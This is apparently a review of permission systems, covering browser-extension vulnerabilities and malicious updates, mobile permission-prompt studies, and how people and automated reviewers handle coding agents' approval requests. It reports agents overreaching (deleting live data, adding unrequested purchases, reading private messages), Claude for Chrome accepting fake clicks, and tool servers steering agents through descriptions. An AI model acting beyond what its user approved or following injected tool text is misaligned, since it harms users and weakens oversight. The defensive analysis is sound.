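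The Google Voice extension turned phone numbers on web pages into links and asked the user to confirm each call, but it displayed the confirmation inside the page. A malicious page could fake both the click on the link and the click to confirm, and so place a call from the user's account. To be safe, a confirmation has to appear where the page cannot reach it. About 15 years later, Claude for Chrome also failed to tell real clicks from fake ones.

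### How much damage permissions prevented

Without a permission system, all 27 extensions with vulnerable cores would have given an attacker the browser's full privileges. Carlini and colleagues sorted them by the worst access an attacker could actually gain.

| Severity | What an attacker could reach | Extensions |
|---|---|---|
| High | The contents of all websites | 12 |
| Medium | Private data such as browsing history, or particular sensitive websites | 8 |
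| Low | Particular websites without sensitive data, or functions that could only annoy the user | 3 |
| None | No permissions | 4 |

Permissions kept 15 of the 27 below high severity. This is good evidence that permissions help in practice, though eight of those 15 still exposed private data or sensitive sites.

The extensions with vulnerable cores requested permissions slightly less often than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected careless programmers to be careless about permissions too, but developers who can't write secure code may still be able to limit the permissions they request.

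The study covered only extensions by well-meaning developers. A malicious developer can request access to every website, and users may grant it. The study also excluded extensions that contained ordinary compiled programs, which none of Chrome's three mechanisms restricted.

### Simple precautions that developers skipped

Developers needed no expertise to load scripts and data over an encrypted connection, or to insert untrusted text as plain text instead of HTML. Even so, 31 of the 100 extensions had at least one vulnerability because their developers had skipped one or both of these precautions.

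Extensions loaded unencrypted scripts into their cores from 13 sites, ten of which already offered the same script over an encrypted connection, so difficulty doesn't explain the developers' mistakes. As with Android apps, the flaws didn't harm the developers' own products, so the developers probably had no reason to notice them. Of the 32 developers the researchers contacted, 19 fixed their extensions, but several later introduced new vulnerabilities.

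Carlini and colleagues concluded that the browser should enforce such precautions. Banning unencrypted scripts and scripts embedded in HTML would have prevented 47 of the 50 core vulnerabilities. About 80% of the extensions would have needed changes, but none would have permanently lost a feature. The researchers advised against banning all unencrypted data because that would have permanently disabled features in 14% of the extensions. Google then imposed similar bans on extensions that used new features of Chrome 18.

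### Extensions that borrowed each other's power

Chrome's design separates extensions from web pages, but one extension can also attack another. Older Firefox extensions all shared one set of global names, so any of them could call another's functions or change its variables. *CrossFire* (Buyukkayhan, Onarlioglu and colleagues, 2016) showed how a malicious extension could use this to make harmless ones act for it.

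Let $A$ be the set of powers an attack needs, $E$ the extensions installed in the browser and $C_e$ the powers that extension $e$ exposes to others. The attack is possible when

$$A \subseteq \bigcup_{e \in E} C_e.$$

The malicious extension doesn't need any of these powers itself. It might get one extension to download a file and another to open it.

The researchers found exploitable flaws in nine of the ten most popular extensions of the older type. They also ran their detection software on 323 random extensions from the top 2,000. It reported 351 vulnerabilities, and a person confirmed 255 of them, so 73% of the reports were correct. Across all 2,000 extensions, the software flagged nothing in at least half. The attack also depends on which extensions the victim has installed, and the researchers did not survey users about this.

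The researchers then tested Mozilla's review process by submitting an extension of about 50 lines. It checked web pages for coding errors, but it also used NoScript, a popular security extension, to open a harmless web address the researchers had chosen. It passed both the automated checks and Mozilla's strictest human review within two days. The call that opened the address was in NoScript's code, so a reviewer would have found no suspicious call to the browser in the submitted extension. This was only one submission, so it doesn't show how often such an extension would pass review.

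Mozilla already had a newer type of extension, built from isolated modules that shared only the functions their developers chose to export. Five of 1,028 such extensions were vulnerable. The two types may differ in other ways, such as complexity, but isolation probably explains much of the difference in vulnerability. CMSWire's *Firefox Extensions Are Malware Magnets* quotes a Mozilla vice president conceding that Firefox's design made the attacks possible.

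An agent's add-ons share the model's input in much the same way, so isolating the malicious server's code would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack.

### Permissions requested but not used

A permission list limits damage only if developers keep it short. In *Are chrome extensions compliant with the spirit of least privilege?* (2022), Picazo-Sanchez, Ortiz-Martin and colleagues compared the permissions requested by 136,018 extensions, downloaded from Chrome's store in December 2019, with the extensions' code. They counted an extension as over-privileged if it requested at least one permission that its code did not appear to use.

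The paper's abstract puts the share of extensions that complied with least privilege at 39.8%, while the introduction puts it at 37.8%. In the detailed results, 55,548 extensions (40.8%) complied and 80,470 (59.2%) were potentially over-privileged. On any of these figures, roughly three in five extensions requested a permission they didn't seem to need.

The true share could be lower, because up to 24% of the extensions could generate more code while running, which static analysis can miss. But the test was also lenient, since it automatically counted an extension as compliant if it requested only access to websites, even all of them. A calculator extension that could read the user's bank pages would have passed if it requested no other permissions.

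Some of the excess permissions were serious. Of 18,991 extensions that requested access to cookies, which sites use to keep people logged in, 12,174 did not use it. Developers may have requested other permissions by mistake. An extension needs the "tabs" permission only to read four details of a tab, such as its address and title, and can use more than 80 other tab functions without it. The researchers suspect that the name confuses developers, but they have no direct evidence.

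Felt, Greenwood and Wagner found in 2011 that only 14.7% of 1,000 Chrome extensions were over-privileged. The studies' methods differ too much to conclude that the share quadrupled.

An extension can also get access that it never requested. Content scripts run inside web pages, so if a user has let a map site see their location, an extension running on that site can get the location too. This is another example of ambient authority, because the browser doesn't distinguish between the extension and the site.

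### The reward for asking early

Chrome's update rule, like Android's in 2011, gives developers a reason to request too much. Users must accept all the permissions an extension requires when they install it. If an update requires more, Chrome warns the user again, but an update can start using a permission it already has without any warning. Chrome thus applies the strict rule that Android relaxes for permissions in the same group:

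$$P' \subseteq P.$$

A developer who expects to add a bookmarks feature next year has a reason to request access to bookmarks now. For new users, the request is one more item in a list they are about to accept anyway. Requesting it later would interrupt every existing user, and some might refuse or remove the extension. Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues suggest that this could explain some of the unused permissions, but they did not ask developers about their motives. A harness that silently accepts any change that adds no authority would give makers of agent add-ons the same incentive to request access early.

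A store could reduce the incentive by also looking at what each version uses. If $U$ is the set of permissions the old code uses and $U'$ the set the new code uses, then

$$U' \setminus U \neq \varnothing$$

means that the update has started using a permission for the first time. The store could send such updates for closer review, or the browser could ask the user. Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues instead propose rejecting over-privileged extensions when developers submit them. Their analysis took about two seconds per extension, so checking everything would be affordable. A dishonest developer could get around either check by adding a pointless call that makes the permission look used from the start, but honest developers would have less reason to ask early.

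### What store review misses

Google reviews extensions before publishing them, but *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) found that "security-noteworthy" extensions had more than 346 million users over about three years. The term covers extensions that contained malware, broke the store's policies or had known vulnerabilities.

| Type of extension | Number | Total users |
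|---|---|---|
| Contained malware | 10,426 | 280 million |
| Broke store policies | 15,404 | 63.3 million |
| Had known vulnerabilities | 184 | 2.9 million |

These totals add up the users of each extension, so someone with three of them counts three times. The first two groups are extensions that Google eventually removed. The figures therefore include what review caught only after publication, but not what it blocked beforehand or what nobody has found, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate for the store's review.

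Extensions with malware stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after their last update. Hsu and colleagues call this a lower bound, since an extension might have been harmful before that update. But extensions could then fetch new code from a server, so some may have become harmful only after their last update. User ratings gave little warning. Among extensions that had ratings, those with malware scored about as well as the benign ones.

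Malicious extensions typically requested four browser permissions, compared with one for benign extensions. The malicious extensions were less likely to request access to all websites in a single line. Instead, a quarter of them listed 198 or more addresses, including many of Google's national sites. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the developers wanted to avoid the in-depth review that a request for all websites can trigger. However, many of these extensions were near-copies of each other, so a few developers may account for the pattern.

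The extension G-Eye is more evidence that permissions help. It had the same code as a malicious extension but lacked two permissions, so the harmful part could not run. An update that added them would make G-Eye dangerous, but a new warning could catch that kind of change.

Google also seems to miss copies of extensions it has already removed. Hsu and colleagues found nine screenshot extensions with identical background code. Google removed three of them for policy violations, on dates spread over two months. In *Did I Vet You Before?*, Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024) looked for such copies among 366,617 extensions collected over four years. They identified 17,021 extensions still in the store that probably broke its rules, and reported that 86% were identical or extremely similar to ones Google had removed. Their software found suspects by looking for similarity, so the 86%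 can't be used to estimate how many rule-breaking extensions of other kinds remain. Most of the extensions in the largest groups of similar extensions only changed the page that opens in a new tab, and many were probably more of a nuisance than a danger.

Ofonagoro (2026), in *Researchers Uncover 319 Chrome Extensions Hijacking Search Traffic*, reported in October that extensions with a combined 13.4 million installs had been sending users' searches through servers that the extensions' operators controlled.

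### Updates that turned hostile

Reviewing an extension at installation can't protect users from later versions, which browsers normally install automatically. An attacker can reach an extension's users by buying the extension from its developer or breaking into the developer's account. Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues cite a warning from the makers of CRXcavator, a tool for checking extensions, that a new owner could add malicious code and send it to every existing user.

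Cyberhaven, which sells software to stop data leaks, lost control of its own extension in December 2024. According to Cyberhaven (2024), an attacker emailed the extension's support address, and an employee followed a link to a genuine Google page that asked for permission on behalf of an outside app. The employee agreed, which let the app publish extensions in Cyberhaven's name without the attacker needing the password. The account had Google's strongest protection and required a second proof of identity at login, but the employee was not asked for one when authorising the app.

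The attacker added malicious code to a clean copy of the extension and uploaded it. The new version passed Google's review and replaced the real one. It collected login data from Facebook, apparently to take over advertising accounts.

Ting (2024), in *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it*, reports that the malicious code was active for about 25 hours and affected only browsers that updated during that time. Cyberhaven's staff removed the malicious package within an hour of discovering it, but the code remained active for about two more hours. Automatic updates delivered both the malicious version and the repaired one, so turning them off would have protected users from the attack but could have left anyone already affected with the malicious version for longer.

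The same campaign hit at least 36 extensions with about 2.6 million users in total, according to a notice from the UAE's Cyber Security Council published by Abu Dhabi's financial centre, ADGM (2025). Several of the extensions listed in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Chrome Browser Extensions* were AI assistants.

Google's page correctly recorded the employee's consent, but one click was enough to give the attacker the power to change software on other people's computers. A store could require a second person to approve each release, or a signature made with a key kept outside the publishing account. Ting says Cyberhaven's signing keys were safe, so a store that required such a signature would have rejected the attacker's version.

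SC Media's *Malicious ModHeader extension pulled from Chrome and Edge stores* (2026) describes a similar case. Version 7.0.18 of ModHeader, an extension with 1.6 million downloads, contained hidden code that could record the websites a user visited and send the list to an outside server every day. The code was off by default, so a tester who only ran the extension might have seen nothing wrong. Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader from their stores in July 2026, but people who had already installed it remained at risk.

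In August 2026, Zanki identified a group of extensions that stole cryptocurrency and passwords (*19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads*). TechSpot reported that they had about 80,000 users (*Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users*, 2026).

The store had approved the malicious Cyberhaven update, so checking it against a fingerprint supplied by the store would not have stopped the attack, although a fingerprint check would have stopped Plugin4Shell. An agent's harness could wait a few days before installing add-on updates that aren't urgent security fixes. Two days would have been long enough to avoid the malicious Cyberhaven version, but hidden code like ModHeader's may go unnoticed for much longer.

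### What Manifest V3 changed

Google announced Manifest V3, a new set of rules for Chrome extensions, in 2020. Its most important security change is that an extension must include all the code it runs. Under the previous rules, Manifest V2, an extension could pass review and then download different code from its developer's server. V3 also tightened the rules against running text as code, and replaced or removed several powerful browser functions. For example, an extension that blocks network requests now generally gives the browser a list of rules instead of inspecting each request itself. This reduces what a malicious extension can read, but developers of ad blockers objected that it also restricts their products.

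In *Manifest V3 Unveiled*, Pantelaios and Kapravelos (2024) converted 517 known malicious extensions to the new Manifest V3 rules. Only 154 (29.8%) still worked, meaning they loaded and tried to contact a known malicious address. When the researchers changed how the extensions included outside code, using a feature V3 still allows, the number rose to 290 (56%).

The first figure overstates the protection. The automatic conversion could break any extension, malicious or not, and the researchers did not report how many harmless extensions would have survived it. An attacker can also rewrite an extension by hand to keep it working, and the second figure shows that at least 56% could be adapted with modest changes. All 517 extensions were written for the old rules, so the experiment can't show what attackers would build for the new ones.

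Manifest V3 does not prevent an extension from requesting permissions it doesn't need. Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues point out that an extension that only changes a background colour can request access to the user's browsing history and send it to someone else.

The ban on remote code does not cover remote data. The malicious Cyberhaven extension downloaded a configuration from the attacker's server specifying which website to target. All the code was already in the package, so the attacker could change the target without submitting another version for review.

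This gap matters more for agents because a tool server can change an agent's behaviour through a description or a reply, without adding code. A marketplace rule like Google's, which requires every add-on to include all its code, would not prevent that.

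## How people respond to permission prompts on phones and computers

Chrome and Android leave many decisions about access to the user. They rely on permission prompts, dialogs that ask a person to allow or refuse an action or a kind of access. A prompt protects someone only if they notice it, understand it and act on what they understand. It also has to appear when they can know the right answer. The chance of an informed decision that holds up later is therefore

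$$P(N)\cdot P(U\mid N)\cdot P(A\mid N,U)\cdot P(F\mid N,U,A),$$

where $N$ stands for noticing the prompt, $U$ for understanding it, $A$ for acting on that understanding, and $F$ for the answer still fitting when the software uses the permission. One low value keeps the whole product low. Clearer wording, for example, does nothing for people who never look.

### Lists that few people read

For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and studied 25 others in a coffee shop in autumn 2011. At the time, Android still listed all of an app's permissions at installation. The coffee shop participants used their own phones and did not know that the researchers worked on security. The researchers asked them to install a coupon app, watched whether they looked at the permission list, and then asked what had been on that screen.

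Of the 24 people in the coffee-shop group whose behaviour the researchers could classify, four (17%) looked at the permissions list. Ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten didn't know it existed. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. The agreement between the two methods is reassuring, but the coffee-shop group was so small that its true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 37%.

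Three of the people who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. This looks like habituation, in which people pay less attention to a prompt that they see often and that is usually harmless. About 90% of apps showed permission warnings at the time. One woman used to worry when apps requested her location, but she stopped caring because so many did.

Reading the list would not have helped most people much. Survey respondents took a quiz on what three permissions allowed, and only 8 of 302 (3%) answered every question correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it included all the right choices and no wrong ones. About half of the individual answers included at least one right choice, so many respondents had some understanding. Android's headings misled some respondents. Android listed the permission to place phone calls under "Services that cost you money", and almost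 as many people thought this let an app charge their credit card as thought it let the app make calls.

The researchers also asked the coffee-shop participants whether an app they had recently used could send text messages without their knowledge. Only 9 of 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. One man who had done some Android programming got it wrong because he didn't know whether texting required a separate permission. To work out what an app couldn't do, a user had to know which of Android's 134 permissions it lacked.

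In the survey, 57% of respondents claimed to have rejected an app because of its permissions. When the researchers asked for details in person, only five of 25 people could give any, and two of those five understood permissions very poorly. Only two of the 25 (8%) had paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and acted on them.

### Prompts that interrupt

A dialog that interrupts someone's work is harder to miss than a list, but people can still approve it without thinking. Microsoft introduced such a dialog in Windows Vista as part of User Account Control. Microsoft's *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control* describes the feature as an attempt to let more people work as standard users, without an administrator's power over the whole computer. Windows asks the user to approve any task that needs more power, which applies the principle of least privilege while letting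 a person decide on the exceptions.

Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010) observed and interviewed 45 Windows users and found that 69% did not correctly use User Account Control, which prompts users before a program gets administrator rights. All 45 worked in administrator accounts, and 91% were unaware of the benefits of low-privilege accounts or the risks of high-privilege ones. In a shorter report that year, Motiee and colleagues added that most participants did not understand the prompts or consider them carefully. Participants could hardly have missed prompts that stopped their work, so the failure was in understanding them.

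### Asking at first use

Android originally showed its permission list at installation because its designers feared that frequent prompts would train people to say "OK" to anything. Felt and colleagues pointed out that most people also dismissed the list, and that it appeared too early. Someone installing a bus app may not see why it wants their location until they tap "find stops near me".

Since version 6.0, released in October 2015, Android has prompted users about each group of dangerous permissions when an app first requests it. Users can refuse one group and keep the app. Felt and colleagues had advised against letting people choose permissions individually until people understood permissions better. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* combined the real settings of 4,636 Android users with interviews and surveys, and found that several misunderstandings were also common under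 the new system.

Even so, people seem to think about these prompts. *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) followed 157 people who used their own phones for six weeks and answered short questions right after some of their decisions. They allowed 84% of requests. One of their main reasons for allowing or refusing a request was whether they thought the app should need the permission. But they were not comfortable with about 10% of the access they had just allowed. At the end of the study, they were not at all comfortable with 29% of the cases the researchers asked about.

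Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, recorded about 36,000 decisions on permission requests by 1,719 people in ten countries and regions. Participants refused 16.7% of requests overall, with rates ranging from 12% in the United States to 33% in Hong Kong. They refused 27% of unexpected requests and 12% of expected ones.

Cao and colleagues had also asked people at installation which permissions they thought an app would require. These predictions were less closely related to later refusals. People refused 14% of the requests they had failed to predict and 10% of those they had predicted. This is probably because people learn what an app needs by using it, which would be a good reason to request permissions after installation.

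The true refusal rate may be higher, because people who care most about privacy were probably less likely to join the study or stay in it. Participants had to install an app that monitored their phones for 30 days, and more than half dropped out.

### One answer for many situations

The first use of a permission may look nothing like later ones. Let $d(a,p,c)$ be the user's decision about app $a$ using permission $p$ in situation $c$. Asking at first use replaces it with

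$$\hat d(a,p,c)=d(a,p,c_1),$$

where $c_1$ is the situation in which Android first asked. If someone lets a bus app read their location to find a stop, Android also lets it read their location later for advertising.

For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified phones for a week and logged 27 million requests for protected resources. About 75% of the requests came when the user had no sign that the app was running, and 60% came while the screen was off. Many were trivial, such as checks for an internet connection. But about every 20 seconds, apps requested one of the 12 permissions that the researchers considered most suitable for prompts, which is too often for anyone to answer a prompt each time.

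After the week, participants looked at screenshots from moments when an app had requested something sensitive. Thirty of the 36 would have blocked at least one request, and together they would have blocked 35% of the requests. They objected more often when the app was in the background (43%) than when it was visible (29%).

*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, a 2017 follow-up by Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, tested how well a person's first answer predicts later ones. About once a day, a prompt on the phones of 131 people asked whether they would have allowed a permission request that had just happened. For the typical participant, a rule that reused the first answer for each app and permission matched 84% of the answers, compared with 25% for the old rule of allowing everything after installation.

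The 84% figure is high because just over half of the participants allowed or refused at least 90% of requests, so one answer nearly always predicted the rest. For the other 47%, whose decisions varied more, the first answer was right only 64% of the time. Android is probably less accurate in practice, because it can prompt when an app only checks which location services exist, then apply the user's answer when the app reads the location.

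In the researchers' simulation, asking again when an app moved into the background raised the average number of prompts from 12 to 16 without making the rule more accurate overall.

In a 2022 study, *Effect of User Expectation on Mobile App Privacy*, Mendes, Brandão and colleagues lent 93 people phones that asked about every use of a dangerous permission, unless the person had answered the same request in the past 30 minutes. Participants gave 65,261 answers and refused 34% of the requests. In 9,950 cases, or 15% of all answers and 45% of refusals, they refused something they had already allowed the same app to do. Android's own rule would have allowed these requests because of the earlier approval.

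The studies disagree about the effect of an app's visibility. Mendes and colleagues found that people allowed 68% of requests from visible apps and 62% from background apps. Expectation mattered far more, with people allowing 92% of the requests they expected and 38% of those they didn't. But they also expected requests from visible apps more often, so visibility may affect decisions mainly by changing what people expect, which a phone can't observe as it can visibility. The studies' participants also differed, since most of those in the later study were students in Portugal and over half had a background in computing.

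Newer versions of Android let people grant narrower permissions. Android 10 lets them share their location only while they are using an app. In Cao and colleagues' study, participants who had this option chose it for two thirds of the location requests they allowed. Android 11 added one-time permissions.

### Why refusal rates run from 16% to 60%

| Study | What people answered | Did refusing block access? | Share refused |
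|---|---|---|---|
| Bonné and colleagues | Android's own prompts, on their own phones | Yes | 16% |
| Cao and colleagues | Android's own prompts, on their own phones | Yes | 17% |
| Mendes and colleagues | Prompts about repeated and background use, on borrowed phones | Yes | 34% |
| Wijesekera and colleagues, 2015 | Questions about screenshots from the past week | No | 35% |
| Wijesekera and colleagues, 2017 | About one question a day on access that had just happened | No | 60% |

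Android usually prompts people while they are trying to use a feature, and refusing may stop it from working. The 16% and 17% figures therefore show how people behave under that pressure, but understate how much access they dislike. In the two studies by Wijesekera and colleagues, participants lost nothing by refusing, so the higher figures from those studies probably overstate how often people would really refuse. Those figures also cover background use, which Android's own prompts mostly leave out.

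A field log is the best source on how often apps use their permissions and what people choose, but it can't record people's reasons. Survey respondents can give reasons, but they forget and may want to appear careful, as is suggested by the 57% who claimed to have rejected an app. Interviewers can press for details, as Felt and colleagues did, but only with small groups. Bonné and colleagues combined a log with questions asked moments after each decision, which relies less on memory. However, frequent questions can change the behaviour being measured. Mendes and colleagues' participants answered about 25 prompts a day, enough to make some people answer automatically.

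A user's refusal also doesn't show that the app would have misused the data. These studies compare a system's choices with what people wanted, and people can be wrong about what is safe.

### Explanations help, but whom?

Developers can add a sentence explaining why their app needs a permission. *Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) tested such explanations with 473 people recruited online. Each person tried four mock-up apps and said whether they would grant a permission. The apps asked either at launch or when the user reached the relevant feature, with or without an explanation. People granted 74% of requests made at launch without an explanation and 92% of those made at the relevant moment with one. The explanation had a larger effect than the timing.

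Participants also felt better informed when they saw an explanation, but when asked what it had said, they answered correctly only 49% of the time. And 37% of people thought the phone's operating system had written the explanation, when it came from the app's developer. Explanations still affected the decisions of people who remembered at least one, so inattention alone doesn't account for the effect. The experiment shows that explanations make people more likely to grant permission, but not that they improve decisions. Dishonest developers can also write explanations, and Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which many of the stated purposes were incorrect.

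Cao and colleagues' own field data seem to support the experiment but aren't good evidence that explanations work. People refused 7% of requests that came with an explanation and 15% of those without. However, some apps show the explanation in their own dialog first, and if the user chooses "Not now", Android's prompt never appears. The 7% leaves out 540 of these refusals. Adding them to the roughly 1,800 explained requests would raise the refusal rate to about 28%, higher than for unexplained requests. That could be too high, because some people may have dismissed the same message several times. The experiment is better evidence because it varied the explanation deliberately and recorded every answer, even though no real data was at stake.

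### The case for keeping prompts

A warning can be useful even if most people ignore it. Five of the 25 people in Felt and colleagues' coffee-shop study knew about permissions and understood them reasonably well. Six had learned about permissions from user reviews or news articles. A few careful readers could therefore protect many others by complaining publicly about an app that asks for too much. This works best for popular apps, because someone who is the only person to see a request has no reviews to consult.

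Saying yes to a permission prompt is not always careless. Cao and colleagues found that about 29% of participants who described themselves as sensitive about privacy rarely refused a request. These people were better at predicting which permissions apps would request, so some of them probably knew what they were allowing.

Prompts may also push developers to use fewer permissions. *Least Privilege Security for Windows 7, Vista and XP* says that Microsoft meant User Account Control to persuade developers to write programs that work without administrator rights, since programs that need those rights have to interrupt their users. Cao and colleagues argue that app developers could treat refusals as hints about which permissions people dislike. Both are arguments about incentives, not measurements of what developers did. The incentive seems stronger when the system asks for each permission at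 first use, because each extra prompt then risks another refusal.

Prompts help only if people pay attention to them, so designers should save them for decisions that matter. Felt and colleagues recommended hiding warnings about permissions that carry no clear risk, and describing what could go wrong instead of naming a technical resource. A system can also make some decisions without asking the user. Android 9, for example, limited background apps' access to the microphone and camera (Cao, 2020, *A Large Scale Study on the Interplay*).

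### Predicting what the user would say

If people can't answer every request, software could learn to answer for them. In their 2017 study, Wijesekera and colleagues trained a model to do this using participants' answers. Its inputs included the type of permission, the time of day, whether the requesting app was visible, which app was on the screen and how often the person had refused similar requests.

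A new user would start with a model trained on other people, then adapt it by answering a few ordinary first-use prompts. After 12 prompts, the model matched 96.8% of the user's answers, an error rate of about 3%, compared with about 15% for Android's rule. Without any answers from the new user, it was right only 56% of the time for people whose decisions varied, barely better than chance.

For ten of the 131 participants, the model had low confidence in some of its predictions, and its median accuracy for them was only 60%. The researchers suggest returning to first-use prompts for such people. Prompting them whenever the model is unsure would soon overwhelm them, because sensitive requests arrive every few seconds.

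The 96.8% measures agreement with hypothetical answers. The model also learns people's misunderstandings, so someone who mistakenly thinks a permission is harmless will teach it to allow that permission. The researchers also assumed that no app would try to exploit the model. A malicious app might wait until it is visible to request contacts, because the model has learned that the user tends to say "yes" then. Wrongly allowing a request also does more harm than wrongly refusing one, because a user can grant access later but can't take back data that an app has already read. A careful system would therefore require more confidence to allow a request than to refuse it.

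### Access through the user's own act

The other approach removes the separate permission prompt. In user-driven access control, which Roesner and colleagues proposed in 2012, an ordinary action also grants the permission. Suppose a messaging app contains a camera button that the operating system draws and controls. When the user presses it, the system treats this as a request to take a picture and gives the app camera access for that purpose, so the app doesn't need standing permission to use the camera.

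A system file picker works in much the same way. The user picks a photo to send, and the app receives that photo but not the rest of the album. Like one of Hardy's capabilities, the choice both identifies the file and grants access to it. Each grant covers only the act that produced it, so the user's first answer isn't applied to later situations it doesn't fit.

The system has to verify that the user really acted. An app that can fake a press, or disguise the camera button as something else, can give itself access. Google Voice and Claude for Chrome both failed this way when they accepted clicks that no person had made.

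Wijesekera and colleagues object that apps use sensitive resources far too often for each use to require a button press, and that many legitimate uses begin without any action by the user. A navigation app must keep reading the phone's location after the driver presses "start", and a backup app may copy photos overnight. One press could cover a whole journey if the system ended the access on arrival, but the overnight backup still needs a lasting permission that someone approves in advance.

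The same difficulty arises when an AI agent chooses its own actions. When the owner of a mail assistant attaches a file and asks for a summary, attaching the file can grant access to it. But if the assistant then decides it needs three more files, the owner has done nothing that shows consent to opening them.

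## How people and automatic reviewers handle agents' approval requests

When an agent tries to do something its owner hasn't clearly agreed to, the harness can pause it and ask for approval. Coding agents such as Claude Code ask before running commands or changing files, which can mean dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. Anthropic's figures suggest that people approve nearly all of them, including dangerous ones. The company now gives most of these decisions to a second model, which catches more harmful actions than people do in Anthropic's tests but still misses some.

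### What a high approval rate shows

In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August, its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Anthropic thinks such high rates suggest that many users approve prompts without reading them.

The rate alone can't show this. Let $d$ be the share of requests that are dangerous, $c$ the share of dangerous requests that people refuse, and $h$ the share of harmless requests that they refuse. The approval rate is

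$$(1-d)(1-h) + d(1-c).$$

An approval rate alone is weak evidence of whether people catch dangerous requests. If one request in a thousand is dangerous and people never refuse a harmless one, they approve 99.9% of requests if they catch every dangerous one and 100% if they catch none. Approval rates can also be high for automatic reviewers, which don't get bored. In a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, its automatic reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests (99%).

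Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, so they don't simply approve whatever they are shown. But this doesn't prove that they should refuse more than 3% of permission prompts. People can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, while they have little reason to object to a request to run the project's tests.

Users' settings are better evidence that many people don't want to review each action. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any code in a language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

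Some of these users may be supervising by watching the agent and interrupting it when needed. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. Watching can catch a bad approach early, but it protects less against a single command that deletes a database, because the damage may be done before anyone can react.

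### Planting a dangerous command

To measure $c$ directly, Anthropic needed requests that it knew were dangerous. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in a test environment instead of on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything harmful.

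The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The company reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate how many commands both stopped and how many both allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
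| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding these testers' decisions to auto mode's would have stopped only six more commands.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the habituation that Felt and colleagues found among phone users. However, testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Habituation also can't explain most of the failures, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

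The testers had less reason to be careful than developers at work, who could lose real files, so the 13.6% probably understates what developers catch on their own computers. Nobody has measured by how much.

Anthropic does not report a false-alarm rate for this test. The rate matters because a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. In March, the company tested an earlier version of auto mode on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and that version wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Auto mode has changed since then, so the 0.4% may not apply to the version that scored 89%.

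Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session caused and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

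This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto describes switching out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual review works better.

### What independent studies found

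Developers describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's testers were. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

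People may overstate how careful they are in surveys, as phone users did when they claimed to have rejected apps. Their answers are more useful for learning what gets their attention. About 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Most said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Based on these preferences, a harness could prompt less often about routine reads and make deletion requests stand out.

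Even attentive users can't properly review an action if the approval prompt leaves out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking them, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt may show a short, routine-looking command to run a setup script but not what the script will do. The reports only cover cases in which something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval fails.

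People without a software background did better when the prompts used plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 of them to supervise an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as adding travel insurance for $12 or reading private messages. Each participant used one of three systems.

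| How the system handled permission | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the person about every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model allowed some actions and asked the person about the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Followed rules the person had set in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

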